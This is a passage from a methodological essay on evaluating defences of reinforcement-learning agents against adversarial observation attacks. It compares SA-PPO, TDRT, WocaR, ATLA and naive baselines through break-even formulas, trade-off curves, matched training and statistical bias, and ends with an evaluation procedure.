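| MAD | 1,836 | 3,624 | 66% |
| Snooping | 1,637 | 3,616 | 64% |
| Robust Sarsa | 489 | 3,283 | 56% |
| Learned adversary | −660 | 3,028 | 49% |

An owner who fears only sensor noise is better off with the naive agent, which gets more reward even when every observation is noisy. Against the learned adversary, the defended agent gets more reward on average once attacks affect about half of all episodes. That threshold is only 21 per cent in Yamabe and colleagues' figures for the same defence and task. The thresholds differ mainly because the naive agent's clean reward was almost twice as high in the 2021 results, so the clean reward lost by using the defence depends heavily on the choice of naive agent.

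A better attack can also raise the break-even share. On Ant, SA-PPO's break-even share is 29 per cent under the 2021 attacks. PA-AD later reduced SA-PPO's reward to −1,296 and the naive agent's to −2,580, which lowers the attacked gain from 3,383 to 1,284 and raises the break-even share to 52 per cent. Each agent's attacked reward is an upper bound on its worst-case reward, so the estimated break-even share could be too high or too low.

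Averaging also gives a point of reward the same weight in a bad episode as in a good one. An owner who mainly wants to avoid very bad episodes would weight them more heavily. On Ant, SA-PPO and TDRT have similar average rewards under attack, but their standard deviations are 391 and 781 respectively. If the rewards followed a normal distribution, about 2 per cent of SA-PPO's attacked episodes would fall below 2,500, compared with 18 per cent of TDRT's. An owner whose robot would be wrecked in such an episode might accept SA-PPO's larger loss of clean reward. Published averages are not enough to make this choice, so it helps if papers also release the reward from each episode.

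The formula also assumes that episodes are independent and that both agents face the same share of attacks. An attacker may prefer easy targets. If attacks affect a share p_N of the naive agent's episodes and p_D of the defended agent's, the defence pays when

clean loss < p_N · (naive agent's own-task loss) − p_D · (defended agent's own-task loss).

On Ant, the naive agent loses 3,870 in own-task reward when attacked. If attackers never attacked a TDRT agent, the defence would give a higher average own-task reward once they attacked more than 2.8 per cent of a naive agent's episodes, instead of 4.4 per cent.

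To include adversary-task reward in the formula, the owner has to judge how harmful it is. A point for opening a window and a point for closing it come from different reward functions, and no measurement can show how many of one are worth one of the other. The owner therefore has to choose a weight h, the number of own-task points they would give up to avoid one point of adversary-task reward.

Take the window-opening agents that an adversary tries to make close the window. TDRT's clean loss is 96, and it lowers the return on the adversary's task from 4,505 to 482. If harm counts only in attacked episodes, and any difference in own-task reward under attack is left aside, the break-even share is

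96 / (96 + 4,023h).

The formula gives 2 per cent at h = 1, 19 per cent at h = 0.1 and 70 per cent at h = 0.01. An evaluator can publish it and let each owner supply h.

### Trade-off curves

Most defences have a setting that controls their strength. The value chosen can decide a comparison, but published results usually show only one. For SA-PPO, Zhang and colleagues tried penalty strengths κ from 0.000001 to 1, trained 21 agents at each, and kept the value whose median agent had the highest worst-case reward. This method ignores clean reward, so it will select a κ that greatly lowers clean reward if that κ slightly improves worst-case reward. This may partly explain why SA-PPO loses so much clean reward on HalfCheetah.

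A trade-off curve compares defences without relying on a single defence strength. The evaluator trains agents at several strengths, runs a new attack against each one, and plots attacked reward against clean reward. At a given clean reward, the better defence is the one with the higher attacked reward.

A curve can also show where a defence stops working. When Zhang and colleagues increased κ step by step on Hopper, SA-PPO's clean reward fell from 3,705 at κ = 0.03, the setting they used elsewhere, to 1,436 at κ = 1. No setting matched the attacked reward of their ATLA agents with a memory, which earned 1,224 under the strongest attack, or 1,772 with an added smoothing penalty. The ATLA agent without a memory earned 976, less than SA-PPO's 1,076.

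Yamabe and colleagues varied the strength λ of the penalties in SA-PPO and TDRT on four Meta-World tasks. On drawer-close, no value of λ gave either method both protection and a high clean reward. The table gives results for two of the other tasks. "Attack" is the return on the adversary's task under the best attack, so lower is better. This return rises as λ falls, although the accompanying text describes a decline.

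| Adversary's task | λ | SA-PPO, clean | SA-PPO, attack | TDRT, clean | TDRT, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| window-close | 0.03 | 4,482 | 1,452 | 4,500 | 1,853 |
| window-close | 0.1 | 4,324 | 987 | 4,512 | 712 |
| window-close | 0.2 | 4,218 | 472 | 4,403 | 512 |
| window-close | 0.3 | 4,367 | 485 | 4,412 | 482 |
| window-close | 0.5 | 4,041 | 499 | 4,351 | 495 |
| drawer-open | 0.03 | 4,799 | 809 | 4,818 | 1,098 |
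| drawer-open | 0.1 | 4,801 | 823 | 4,860 | 792 |
| drawer-open | 0.2 | 4,766 | 670 | 4,843 | 394 |
| drawer-open | 0.3 | 4,161 | 403 | 4,802 | 378 |
| drawer-open | 0.5 | 3,984 | 405 | 4,839 | 413 |

Comparing the two methods at the same λ is unfair to SA-PPO, because TDRT's penalty fades during the episode and is therefore weaker overall. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 500 steps, for example, its average weight is about a fifth of SA-PPO's. TDRT might keep more clean reward because it smooths less, rather than because of the penalty's timing.

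On that estimate, TDRT at λ = 0.5 in the sweep applies about as much total smoothing as SA-PPO at λ = 0.1. For window-close, the clean rewards at these settings are 4,351 for TDRT and 4,324 for SA-PPO, but the adversary-task returns are 495 and 987. For drawer-open, the clean rewards are 4,839 and 4,801, and the adversary-task returns are 413 and 823. At nearly equal clean reward, the adversary-task return under TDRT is about half that under SA-PPO, so the timing does seem to help on these tasks.

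The curves are not smooth, however. For window-close, SA-PPO's clean reward rises from 4,218 to 4,367 when λ goes from 0.2 to 0.3, although a stronger penalty should not increase it. Because neighbouring settings can vary this much, small gaps between two curves are weak evidence of a real difference.

When no two agents have the same clean reward, an evaluator can compare one agent with a mixture of two others. In Yamabe and colleagues' reward-minimising test on Hopper, TDRT had a clean reward of 3,214. Using the naive agent in a random 17 per cent of episodes and SA-PPO in the rest would give the same clean reward. Under attack, this mixture would average about 1,447, compared with 1,345 for TDRT. If the measured averages are accurate, TDRT is not the best choice on Hopper, whatever share of episodes is attacked.

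### Choosing a policy between episodes

A fixed defended agent incurs its clean loss in every episode, even when nobody attacks. An adaptive defence is meant to avoid this by changing policy according to the attacks it meets. As Yamabe and colleagues describe it, a method by Liu and colleagues (2024) prepares several robust policies in advance and uses the rewards from earlier episodes to choose the one that does best under the present attack. The method is meant to handle several types of attack, including some that are not designed to minimise the agent's reward. Yamabe and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they study one fixed policy in an unchanging environment.

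Whether switching between agents is worthwhile depends on how quickly the defender notices an attack. Suppose a defender on Ant switches between the naive agent and TDRT. Using the naive agent gains 108 points in each episode without an attack and loses 2,356 in each attacked episode before the switch, so one attacked episode cancels the gains from about 22 quiet ones. With the 2021 HalfCheetah figures for SA-PPO, where the defence reduces clean reward much more, one attacked episode cancels the gains from little more than one quiet episode.

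An adversary can exploit the switching rule. Suppose the defender uses TDRT after an attacked episode and the naive agent after a quiet one, and the adversary attacks every second episode. The naive agent then faces every attack, and TDRT runs only in the quiet episodes. The average reward on Ant is (850 + 4,612) / 2 = 2,731. The naive agent alone would average 2,785 and TDRT alone would average 3,909, so the adaptive defender does worse than either.

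This rule is cruder than one a researcher would propose, but it shows why testing an adaptive defence in single episodes is not enough. The evaluator should run long sequences with an adversary that knows the switching rule, and report the total reward. A defender that switches based on its own reward may also fail to react to a behaviour-targeted attack that leaves that reward unchanged.

### Brightness, rotation and other natural changes

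Clean reward measures performance in the training environment. In use, a camera may be slightly tilted or its picture too bright, even without an adversary. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested how such changes affect agents that play Atari games. The tests altered brightness and contrast, blurred, rotated or shifted the image, changed its perspective, and added compression artefacts. None of these changes uses information about the agent.

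Small changes to the image greatly reduced scores. In BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees reduced the average score to 2, while an attack designed to change the agent's actions reduced it to 15. In Pong, shifting the image two pixels along one axis and one along the other reduced the score to −21, the lowest possible. Korkmaz also reports that adversarially trained agents were more vulnerable to several of these changes than ordinarily trained agents. One of the defended agents was a version of SA-DQN, a smoothing defence.

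This does not contradict SA-DQN's robustness within its own budget of one brightness step in 255. The brightness test for Pong multiplied each pixel value by 1.7 and added 40, so a pixel at 100 would become 210. Shifting an image by one pixel can also change values at the edge of an object by far more than one step. Such changes may still look slight to a viewer. On a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity, the change of perspective in Pong was 0.014 from the original image, compared with 0.613 for the designed attack.

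The size of the changes explains why the defence might give no protection, but not why a defended agent would do worse than a naive one. The result also covers only Atari games and image observations. The 2021 results suggest that a defence can help against small random errors in walking tasks. On HalfCheetah, random noise within the budget reduced the naive agent's reward by 1,631 points and SA-PPO's by only 13, although the naive agent's total was still higher.

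An evaluator can test the naive and the defended agent under the same natural changes, such as a rotated image, without training an adversary. The evaluator needs to test each change at several strengths, because a strength that is harmless in one game may ruin the agent's performance in another. Korkmaz rotated the image by 1.4 degrees in BankHeist but by 5 degrees in TimePilot.

The results fit into the break-even calculation as a third kind of episode. Suppose that 10 per cent of episodes on Ant involve a faulty sensor, and that TDRT earns 500 points less than the naive agent in them. With the clean loss of 108 and the attacked gain of 2,356, the two agents break even when

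(0.9 − p) · 108 + 0.1 · 500 = p · 2,356,

which gives p = 6.0 per cent instead of 4.4.

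## Matching the naive and the defended agent

The clean loss and the attacked gain in the break-even formula each compare two agents, so they measure the effect of a defence only if the agents are otherwise identical. Agents in published comparisons often differ in other ways. The defended agent may have a different network, train for longer or go through a wider search for good settings. In one case from 2021, a defence appears to lower clean reward by 960 points or raise it by 548, depending on the choice of naive agent.

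### A grid of training regimes and tests

An evaluator can arrange the experiment in a grid, with a row for each training method and a column for each test. The column without an attack gives the clean reward and the floor on each adversary's task. A random-noise column shows how the agents handle errors that no adversary chose. Each reward-minimising attack and each adversary's task needs its own column, because resistance to one goal may not carry over to another. Comparing cells within a row shows how an attack affects one agent, and comparing cells within a column shows the effect of training under the same condition.

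| Training regime | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, longer training | Naive | Extra training |
| Random noise on every observation | Naive | Unreliable observations without an adversary |
| Full defence | Naive | Everything the defence changes |
| Full defence | Random noise | What the defence adds to mere exposure to errors |
| Defence without one part | Full defence | The contribution of that part |

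An agent trained with random noise is a useful control because it takes little extra work to train. If a defended agent does better under attack than the naive agent but no better than the noise-trained one, the more demanding part of the defence has added nothing. Zhang and colleagues, Liang and colleagues and Yamabe and colleagues all test agents under random noise in their main comparisons, but none of them includes an agent trained with noise.

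When a defence combines several ideas, removing one part at a time helps show what each contributes. Liang and colleagues removed the state weights from WocaR, so that its smoothing penalty counted all states equally, and separately added the weights to SA-PPO. Both methods were more robust with the weights on all four walking tasks. This is better evidence for the weights than WocaR's overall score, which also reflects its worst-case estimate and its network.

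The grid also shows where an apparent gain in robustness comes from. With C for clean reward, A for attacked reward, and N and D for the naive and the defended agent,

(C_N − A_N) − (C_D − A_D) = (C_N − C_D) + (A_D − A_N).

The left side is the reduction in own-task loss, and the right side is the clean loss plus the attacked gain. A drop in clean reward therefore counts towards the reduction as much as an equal rise in attacked reward.

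### A memory in only one of the agents

The strongest HalfCheetah agent in the 2021 experiments combined ATLA with a smoothing penalty and an LSTM, which gave it memory. Zhang and colleagues also trained naive agents with and without an LSTM, so their results show how much the choice of naive baseline affects the comparison.

| HalfCheetah agent | Clean reward | Lowest attacked reward |
|---|---|---|
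| Naive, no memory | 7,117 | −660 |
| Naive, LSTM | 5,609 | −886 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| ATLA, LSTM, smoothing | 6,157 | 4,806 |

The defended agent's clean reward is 960 points lower than that of the naive agent without a memory, but 548 points higher than that of the naive LSTM agent. Only the second comparison holds the network fixed, so only it can isolate the effect of the defence. Adding the memory to a naive agent lowers clean reward by 1,508 points, and the defence then recovers 548 of them.

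An owner who could have used the naive agent without a memory still loses the 960 points. For that owner, the defended agent breaks even when about 15 per cent of episodes are attacked, or 960 / (960 + 5,466). For an owner who needs an LSTM for other reasons, the defended agent does better with and without an attack. An evaluator should report both comparisons and state which one measures the defence.

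The same switch of baseline changes the sign on Walker2d as well:

| Task | Defended agent's clean reward | Difference from naive, no memory | Difference from naive, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,291 | +124 | +231 |
| Walker2d | 3,842 | −630 | +1,057 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,157 | −960 | +548 |
| Ant | 5,359 | −328 | −337 |

In the HalfCheetah results, the effect of smoothing depends on the agent's other parts. The ATLA agent with smoothing scored 391 points higher than the one without it, but smoothing cut the clean reward almost in half for an agent with no memory or trained adversary. An evaluator therefore has to test combinations of parts and not just add up their separate effects.

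The naive and defended agents should also use the same training algorithm. On the video game BankHeist, Liang and colleagues combined WocaR with A2C and scored 1,089 without an attack and 879 under the PA-AD attack at 3/255. Compared with a naive A2C agent, the defended agent lost 139 points without an attack and gained 565 under attack. Compared with their naive DQN agent, it would have lost 219 and gained 777.

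### Steps, updates and hours

Even the comparison between the two LSTM agents on HalfCheetah is not fully matched. Their learning rates and exploration bonus were the same, but the naive agent trained for 2 million steps and the defended one for 5 million. Zhang and colleagues also tested the defended agent during training. At 2 million steps, its clean reward was 5,567, 42 points below the naive agent's.

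Counting steps is harder than it looks when an adversary trains too. ATLA collects one batch of experience to update the agent and another to update the adversary. If the 5 million steps cover both, the agent had learned from only 2 million of them at the 80 per cent mark, where its clean reward was 5,956. That would be a gain of 347. Liang and colleagues later trained ATLA for 2 million steps in total and got a clean reward of 4,817, a loss of 792 against the same naive agent. The estimated effect on clean reward thus runs from −792 to +548, depending on how one matches the training. (A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is also not quite the same as a finished short run, because a schedule such as a falling learning rate depends on the planned length.)

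Two agents can train for the same number of environment steps and still get different numbers of gradient updates. PPO collects a batch and passes over it several times, so an agent with smaller batches or more passes gets more updates from the same experience. For Hopper, Liang and colleagues list 976 rounds of collecting and updating for the naive agent and 2,441 for ATLA.

Defences without a trained adversary need no additional experience, but each update takes more computation. SA-PPO has to bound how far a false observation could move the agent's action. WocaR does this too, and also searches for the worst action an adversary could provoke. The table shows training times from two papers in hours, with millions of steps in brackets for the first two tasks. Every method used about 3 million steps on the window tasks.

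| Method | Hopper (Liang) | Ant (Liang) | window-close (Yamabe) | window-open (Yamabe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive PPO | – | – | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| SA-PPO | 3.0 (2) | 8.9 (10) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| TDRT | – | – | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| RAD | – | – | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| RADIAL | 3.2 (4) | 10.2 (10) | – | – |
| WocaR | 2.3 (2) | 8.7 (7.5) | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| ATLA | 5.6 (5) | 12.8 (10) | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| PA-ATLA | 5.2 (5) | 12.3 (10) | 8.0 | 8.5 |

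The two papers used different processors, so only rankings within a paper are meaningful. Adversarial training is the slowest in both. In Yamabe and colleagues' figures, ATLA takes 3.5 to 4 times as long as the naive agent for the same number of steps. WocaR is faster than SA-PPO on both tasks in its own paper, partly because it used fewer steps on Ant, but Yamabe and colleagues measured it as 58 to 69 per cent slower. Implementation details probably account for much of this difference. The text of the WocaR paper also gives 4 hours for WocaR on Ant and at least 7 for the ATLA methods, which conflicts with the paper's own table.

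No single rule for matching suits every question. Giving each method the same number of training steps tests how much it learns from limited experience, and favours methods that converge quickly. On HalfCheetah, Liang and colleagues found that WocaR led PA-ATLA under PA-AD by 429 points when each method trained for its usual length, and by 1,184 when each trained for 2 million steps. On Walker2d, cutting RADIAL from 4 million steps to 2 million reduced its clean reward from 5,251 to 2,143, so the equal-step comparison used a half-trained agent. More training does not always improve reward under attack. The ATLA agent on Walker2d earned 1,544 under PA-AD after 2 million steps and 1,224 after 5 million.

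It is safest to compare the defended agent with two naive agents, one trained for as many steps as the defended agent itself learned from and one trained with as much total computation as the whole defence. In the 7.8 hours that ATLA needed for the window-close task, naive PPO could have trained for more than 10 million steps. Zhang and colleagues report that longer training may slightly improve a naive agent's clean reward but does not help it against strong attacks. If that holds elsewhere, adding the compute-matched agent will mostly show that the defence loses more clean reward.

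### Tuning, checkpoints and other settings

A method that gets more tuning trials has more chances of a lucky result. Yamabe and colleagues searched four learning rates for the policy, four for the value function and two exploration bonuses, which makes 32 combinations if they tried them all. For RAD and WocaR they also searched three learning rates for another network, which would make 96. If results varied between settings purely by chance, following a normal distribution, the best of 32 would lie about 2.1 standard deviations above the average and the best of 96 about 2.5. The difference is modest, but it always favours the method with more settings to tune.

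The rule for choosing among the trials matters more. Yamabe and colleagues kept the setting with the highest clean reward, which can favour a weak version of a defence, while Zhang and colleagues chose the strength of SA-PPO's penalty by worst-case reward alone. Agents with the same method name in the two papers were therefore tuned for opposite aims. An evaluator should fix one rule that uses both rewards, such as choosing the highest attacked reward among settings that keep at least 95 per cent of the naive agent's clean reward. The final test should include attacks that were not used for tuning.

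Choosing a checkpoint is another form of tuning. The next table follows the Hopper agent that combined ATLA, an LSTM and smoothing, under the Robust Sarsa attack.

| Share of training completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reward | 3,440 | 1,161 | 3,013 | 3,569 | 3,291 |
| Attacked reward | 716 | 631 | 1,089 | 3,181 | 2,244 |

An evaluator who kept the best checkpoint would report an attacked reward 937 points higher than one who kept the last. Either rule is acceptable if it applies to every agent. Keeping the best checkpoint for the defended agent and the last for the naive one would mix the effect of checkpoint selection with the effect of the defense.

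If each agent keeps the observation scaling from its own training, as in the experiments of Yamabe and colleagues, the same ε can favour one of them. Suppose a joint angle had a standard deviation of 0.2 radians during the naive agent's training and 0.1 during the defended agent's, perhaps because the defended agent moves more cautiously. At ε = 0.3, the adversary can shift the naive agent's reading by up to 0.06 radians but the defended agent's by only 0.03. Each agent can keep its own scaling as part of its network, but the evaluator should define the perturbation budget in physical units or on one common scale.

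Both agents should choose their actions in the same way during the test. On the walking tasks, Liang and colleagues add random noise to the policy's mean action during training but use the mean action alone in the test. This could matter for smoothing, because its penalty is proportional to the squared difference between two mean actions divided by the variance of the noise. An agent can therefore cut the penalty to a quarter by doubling the standard deviation of its noise, without bringing the mean actions closer. This kind of smoothness disappears when the noise is removed for the test. Testing both agents with and without action noise would reveal the problem.

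### The budget in training and the budget in the test

Most defences need a perturbation budget, ε_train, during training, and the evaluator gives the adversary a budget, ε_test. Researchers often set the two equal, which gives the defender advance knowledge of the attacker's strength. Yamabe and colleagues point out that a real defender does not have this knowledge, so they describe TDRT as smoothing over a region that the defender chooses.

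Protection against perturbations larger than ε_train depends on the defence. Suppose smoothing ensures that any two observations within ε_train of each other lead to action distributions at most 0.05 apart in total variation distance. Observations 3ε_train apart then lead to action distributions at most 0.15 apart, because three steps of size ε_train connect them. Protection therefore fades gradually if the smoothness also holds at the observations in between, which is not certain because training checks it only around the states the agent visits.

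By contrast, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value keeps choosing the same action until another action's estimate overtakes it, and then switches entirely. The RoadRunner results of Liang and colleagues show how sudden the loss can be.

| RoadRunner agent | Clean reward | PA-AD, 1/255 | PA-AD, 3/255 | PGD, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive DQN | 45,527 | 842 | 203 | 0 |
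| SA-DQN | 44,638 | 38,432 | 5,516 | 20,678 |
| RADIAL | 44,675 | 36,310 | 1,290 | 38,576 |
| WocaR | 44,156 | 38,954 | 8,239 | 38,720 |

At a budget of 1/255, all three defences look successful and nearly equal. Under PA-AD at 3/255, SA-DQN keeps 14 per cent of its reward at 1/255, RADIAL 4 per cent and WocaR 21 per cent. The results at 1/255 do not predict these losses. The PGD results at 3/255 do not show them for RADIAL or WocaR either, so a larger budget is informative only with a strong attack.

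A second small grid is useful here, with ε_train as rows and ε_test as columns. The naive agent is the row ε_train = 0, and the column ε_test = 0 holds the clean rewards. Cells where the two budgets match show how the defence performs under the conditions it was trained for. Cells where ε_test is larger show what happens when the defender underestimated the attacker, and cells where it is smaller show how much reward the owner loses by training for a stronger attack than the one that occurs. Liang and colleagues tested several budgets on Hopper and Walker2d against all their defended agents. In the Meta-World experiments of Yamabe and colleagues, the sweep from 0.05 to 0.5 covers only naive agents, so it shows how attacks grow stronger but not at what budget the defences fail.

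Using the same ε_train for two defences may be unfair, because one may work best when it trains with a larger budget than it will face. It makes more sense to treat ε_train as a setting of each defence and tune it under the common rule. If the budget changes during training, as in WocaR, where it grows slowly, the report should give the whole schedule, not just the final value.

### Attacks made for the naive agent

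Each finished agent needs new adversaries trained against it. Running one adversary on both agents exposes them to the same attack, but an adversary trained against the naive agent learns to exploit that agent's mistakes, so the test is easier for the defended agent. Suppose the naive agent earns 500 under this adversary, and the defended agent earns 2,500 under the same adversary but only 900 under one trained against the defended agent. Using the first adversary for both agents would give the defended agent a gain of 2,000 under attack, when the evidence supports only 400. Replaying a fixed recording of false observations is an even weaker test, because the defended agent soon reaches states that the recording does not fit.

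Results from the Snooping attack indicate how much an attack can weaken when it is transferred, even between very similar policies. Zhang and colleagues trained an imitation of each agent on 100 episodes of its observations and actions, computed MAD attacks on the imitation and fed the resulting observations to the real agent. On Ant, the naive agent lost 2,019 points this way, compared with 3,928 when MAD was computed on the agent itself. On Hopper, it lost 933 compared with 1,757. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the transferred attack did slightly more damage than the direct one. The effect of transfer is therefore hard to predict, and a defended agent will usually resemble the naive one less than an imitation trained to copy it does.

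Transferred attacks remain useful because they represent an attacker who can study an older or public version of the agent but has no access to the one in use. They also help check the fresh attacks. If an adversary made for the naive agent does more damage to the defended agent than any adversary trained against the defended agent, the training of the fresh adversaries has failed. Running every adversary on every agent takes little compute compared with training the adversaries, so an evaluator can run them all and keep the most damaging result for each agent. Transfer in both directions can then only tighten the bounds, apart from sampling error.

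### Defences from different papers

An evaluator who wants to compare defences from several papers can use the released agents or train new ones. Released agents keep their original tuning and avoid the risk of a faulty reimplementation, but their networks, training lengths and scaling may differ. Retraining lets the evaluator match all of these, though a poor result may then reflect a mistake or a bad choice of settings.

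Copying published numbers is the weakest option. Liang and colleagues write that they reproduced the ATLA results, but their ATLA averages exactly match those of Zhang and colleagues on all four tasks, both without an attack and under four attacks. New training runs would be unlikely to produce identical averages, so the figures were presumably copied. That version of ATLA has an LSTM and a smoothing penalty, whereas the naive agent in the same table has no memory.

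A defence's clean reward relative to the naive agent's can change considerably after retraining. In the WocaR paper, WocaR's clean reward ranges from 15 per cent below the naive agent's to 14 per cent above it on the four walking tasks, and averages about 2 per cent below. In the Meta-World experiments of Yamabe and colleagues, WocaR's average clean reward over the ten tasks is 24 per cent below the naive agent's. The tasks may be less suited to WocaR, the change from an LSTM to a network without memory may have hurt it, or its settings may have been wrong. Running the retrained version on one of the original tasks would help to separate these explanations. If its clean reward there is well below the published figure, its results on other tasks are weak evidence about the defence.

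Published papers already report many of the items a matched comparison needs, but not the same ones.

| Item | Zhang (2021) | Liang | Yamabe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Naive agents with and without LSTM | LSTM for WocaR, none for the naive agent | Same layers for all defences |
| Training length | ATLA longer than naive on three of four tasks | Usual lengths, plus a test at equal steps | About 3 million steps each in the timing test |
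| Choice of settings | Worst-case reward, for SA-PPO's penalty | Grid search | Clean reward |
| Test budgets for defended agents | One per task | Several, on two tasks | One on Meta-World |
| Agent trained with random noise | No | No | No |

The best plan is to retrain every method under matched conditions and also test any released agents, using the same attacks and search for both. If a defence ranks well in only one of the two comparisons, the evaluator should look for the cause before publishing a ranking.

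### The procedure

1. Write down the agent's own task, the adversary's tasks, the values of ε_test and the minimum acceptable clean reward before training anything.
2. Fix the training algorithm, the network, the kind of memory and the scale in which ε is measured. If a defence requires a different network, train a naive agent with that network too.
3. List the rows of the grid: a naive agent, a naive agent with longer training, an agent trained with random noise, each full defence, and versions of each defence without one of its parts.
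4. Give every row the same number of tuning trials and choose settings and checkpoints by one rule. Reserve some attacks for the final test.
5. Train several agents per row from different random seeds. Record the steps each agent learned from, the total steps including the adversary's, the gradient updates and the hours.
6. Measure clean reward and the floor on every adversary's task, with the same method of choosing actions for all agents. Exclude agents below the minimum clean reward from the ranking, but report them.
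7. Train fresh adversaries against every remaining agent, for every goal and every ε_test, with the same attack types and the same search effort.
8. Run each adversary on all the other agents as well, and at every larger budget. Keep the most damaging result in each cell.
9. If a transferred attack beats the fresh ones, or if damage falls as the budget grows, extend the search for that agent and repeat the comparison.
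10. Calculate the clean loss, the attacked gain and the reduction in the adversary's gain against the naive agent with the same network and training length. Give the same differences against the best naive agent of any kind.
11. Publish the full grid, the settings tried, the trained agents and the adversaries, so that others can add new attacks without repeating the training.

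## Training runs, episodes and averages

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported a clean reward of 3,705 ± 2 for the SA-PPO agent on Hopper. The 2 is the standard deviation over 50 episodes, so the standard error of the average is about 0.3. This small error applies only to the one trained network that was tested. A second SA-PPO agent, trained with the same settings but a different random seed, might earn a higher or lower reward.

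### Three sources of spread

Episodes of one agent differ because starting positions vary and the agent may choose its actions partly at random. Agents trained by the same method differ because each starts with random network weights and learns from random experience. Adversaries trained against the same agent differ for the same reasons. Fixing the random seed doesn't always remove the differences between runs, because calculations on graphics processors can vary slightly (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*).

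Suppose an evaluator trains n agents, trains one adversary against each, and runs K episodes per agent. The standard error of the average attacked reward is then

√[ (σ²_agent + σ²_adversary) / n + σ²_episode / (nK) ].

Suppose reward has standard deviations of 500 between agents, 300 between adversaries and 800 between episodes. With one agent, one adversary and 50 episodes, the standard error of the mean is 594, but an evaluator who counts only the variation between episodes would calculate 113. Running 5,000 episodes with the same agent and adversary lowers the true standard error only to 583. Running ten episodes with each of five agents, each facing its own adversary, lowers it to 284 with the same 50 episodes in total.

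The results of Yamabe and colleagues hint that training runs do differ this much. On window-close, SA-PPO's clean reward rose unexpectedly when its penalty grew from 0.2 to 0.3. That rise is more than six standard errors if the standard error counts only variation between episodes. The most likely cause is a difference between the two training runs.

Even the spread between episodes is hard to measure from 50 episodes. Zhang and colleagues report two results for what appears to be the same HalfCheetah agent, 6,157 ± 852 and 6,300 ± 261. A single episode with a reward near zero would explain most of the difference.

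### The median of 21 agents

To account for variation between agents, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with the same settings for each method and task. They attacked all of them with random noise, the critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa, ranked them by each agent's lowest reward under these attacks, and selected the median agent. They then tested only that agent against the learned adversaries, and the main tables report its rewards.

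This rule prevents a single lucky or disastrous run from determining a method's result. It is also fair to the naive agent if both sides follow it. The reward of the eleventh of 21 agents is only an estimate of the method's true median. Also publishing the rewards of the sixth and sixteenth agents would give a 97 per cent confidence interval for the median without further training.

The median does not show how much agents trained with the same method vary. If all 21 agents from one method earn 2,500 under attack, and another method produces 11 agents that earn 2,500 and ten that earn nothing, both methods have a median of 2,500. But someone who trains a single agent with the second method has an almost even chance of getting one that earns nothing under attack.

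The agents are also ranked before being attacked by learned adversaries, which produced the lowest reward for 23 of the 28 reported agents. An agent in the middle of the ranking under weaker attacks may be near the top or bottom under this stronger one. Compute is the obvious reason for the shortcut, since training 100 to 200 adversaries for each of 21 agents would mean 2,100 to 4,200 per method and task. Attacking the sixth, eleventh and sixteenth agents would only triple the compute and give some idea of the spread.

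The selected agent has the median robustness, but not necessarily the median clean reward. If clean reward has a standard deviation of 500 points across agents and is only weakly related to robustness, the clean loss calculated from two such agents has a standard error of about 700, even though the researchers trained 42 agents to find them.

### One agent for each result

Yamabe and colleagues do not state how many agents they trained for each task and method with the final settings. Every "±" in their tables is a standard deviation over 50 episodes. The naive agents' clean rewards match the target rewards, so one naive agent per task apparently served as both the agent under attack and the target policy for the opposite task. The safest reading is that each result comes from one agent, the one with the highest clean reward in a search over settings. An agent can score highest in such a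 search because of a lucky seed as easily as because of a good setting.

The ten tasks provide some repetition. TDRT has a higher clean reward than SA-PPO on all ten. If neither method were better, one of them would score higher on all ten by chance only once in 512 times. This is stronger evidence about the two methods than any number of episodes from one pair of agents. It applies only to the penalty strength used for both, at which TDRT smooths less overall.

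### The lowest of a hundred results

Reporting only the most damaging of many attacks biases the result downward. Suppose an evaluator trains 100 adversaries against one agent, and the agent's true average reward is 2,000 under each. The standard deviation between episodes is 800, about what Zhang and colleagues found for SA-PPO on Hopper under its strongest adversary. An average over 50 episodes then has a standard error of 800/√50 = 113. The lowest of 100 independent, normally distributed averages lies about 2.5 standard errors, or 280 points, below the true value, so the evaluator would report roughly 1,720 instead of 2,000.

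With ten adversaries the bias would be about 174 points, and with 200 it would be about 311. Real adversaries differ in strength, and the bias nearly disappears when one is clearly the strongest. An incomplete search has the opposite effect, raising the measured reward above the worst case, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

The bias can also differ between the naive and the defended agent, even when both are tested with the same number of adversaries and episodes. Hopper provides an extreme example. Under their strongest adversaries, the naive agent earned 636 ± 9 and SA-PPO earned 1,076 ± 791. If each agent had faced 100 equally strong adversaries, chance would have lowered the naive agent's reported reward by about 3 points and SA-PPO's by about 280. SA-PPO's true gain under attack would then be about 720 points instead of the published 440.

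Evaluators keep the highest adversary-task reward they find, which biases the result upwards. Yamabe and colleagues searched up to 16 settings for the learned adversary and 30 for BIA, and kept the one with the highest reward. They don't say whether they then tested that setting on new episodes. In the door-unlock row, the naive agent earned 3,421 ± 974 under the learned adversary. If all 16 adversaries were equally strong and the reported reward came from the same 50 episodes used to choose the adversary, about 240 of those points would be due to chance.

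The evaluator can remove this downward bias by choosing the adversary on one set of episodes and measuring the agent's reward against it on fresh ones. In the example, choosing takes 5,000 episodes, and another 500 with the chosen adversary give an unbiased average with a standard error of 36. This average still only estimates an upper bound on the agent's worst-case reward. If noise led the evaluator to choose a slightly weaker adversary, the bound is a little looser.

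The same remedy works for choosing checkpoints, settings and agents. Agarwal and colleagues show what can go wrong without it in a case study on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with only 100,000 training steps each. Results for CURL came from a procedure that included taking a maximum over evaluations, while results for an older method, DER, came from the end of training. CURL looked better, but when the researchers applied its procedure to DER, DER scored far above CURL's published results.

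### An average gain of 28.2 per cent

Yamabe and colleagues calculated TDRT's average gain of 28.2 per cent in clean reward over SA-PPO by taking the mean of the percentage gains on the ten Meta-World tasks. The gains of 96.5 per cent on drawer-close and 82.5 per cent on door-unlock contribute 17.9 of the 28.2 points. The gains on the other eight tasks range from 1.0 to 33.9 per cent.

| Calculation | TDRT's gain over SA-PPO |
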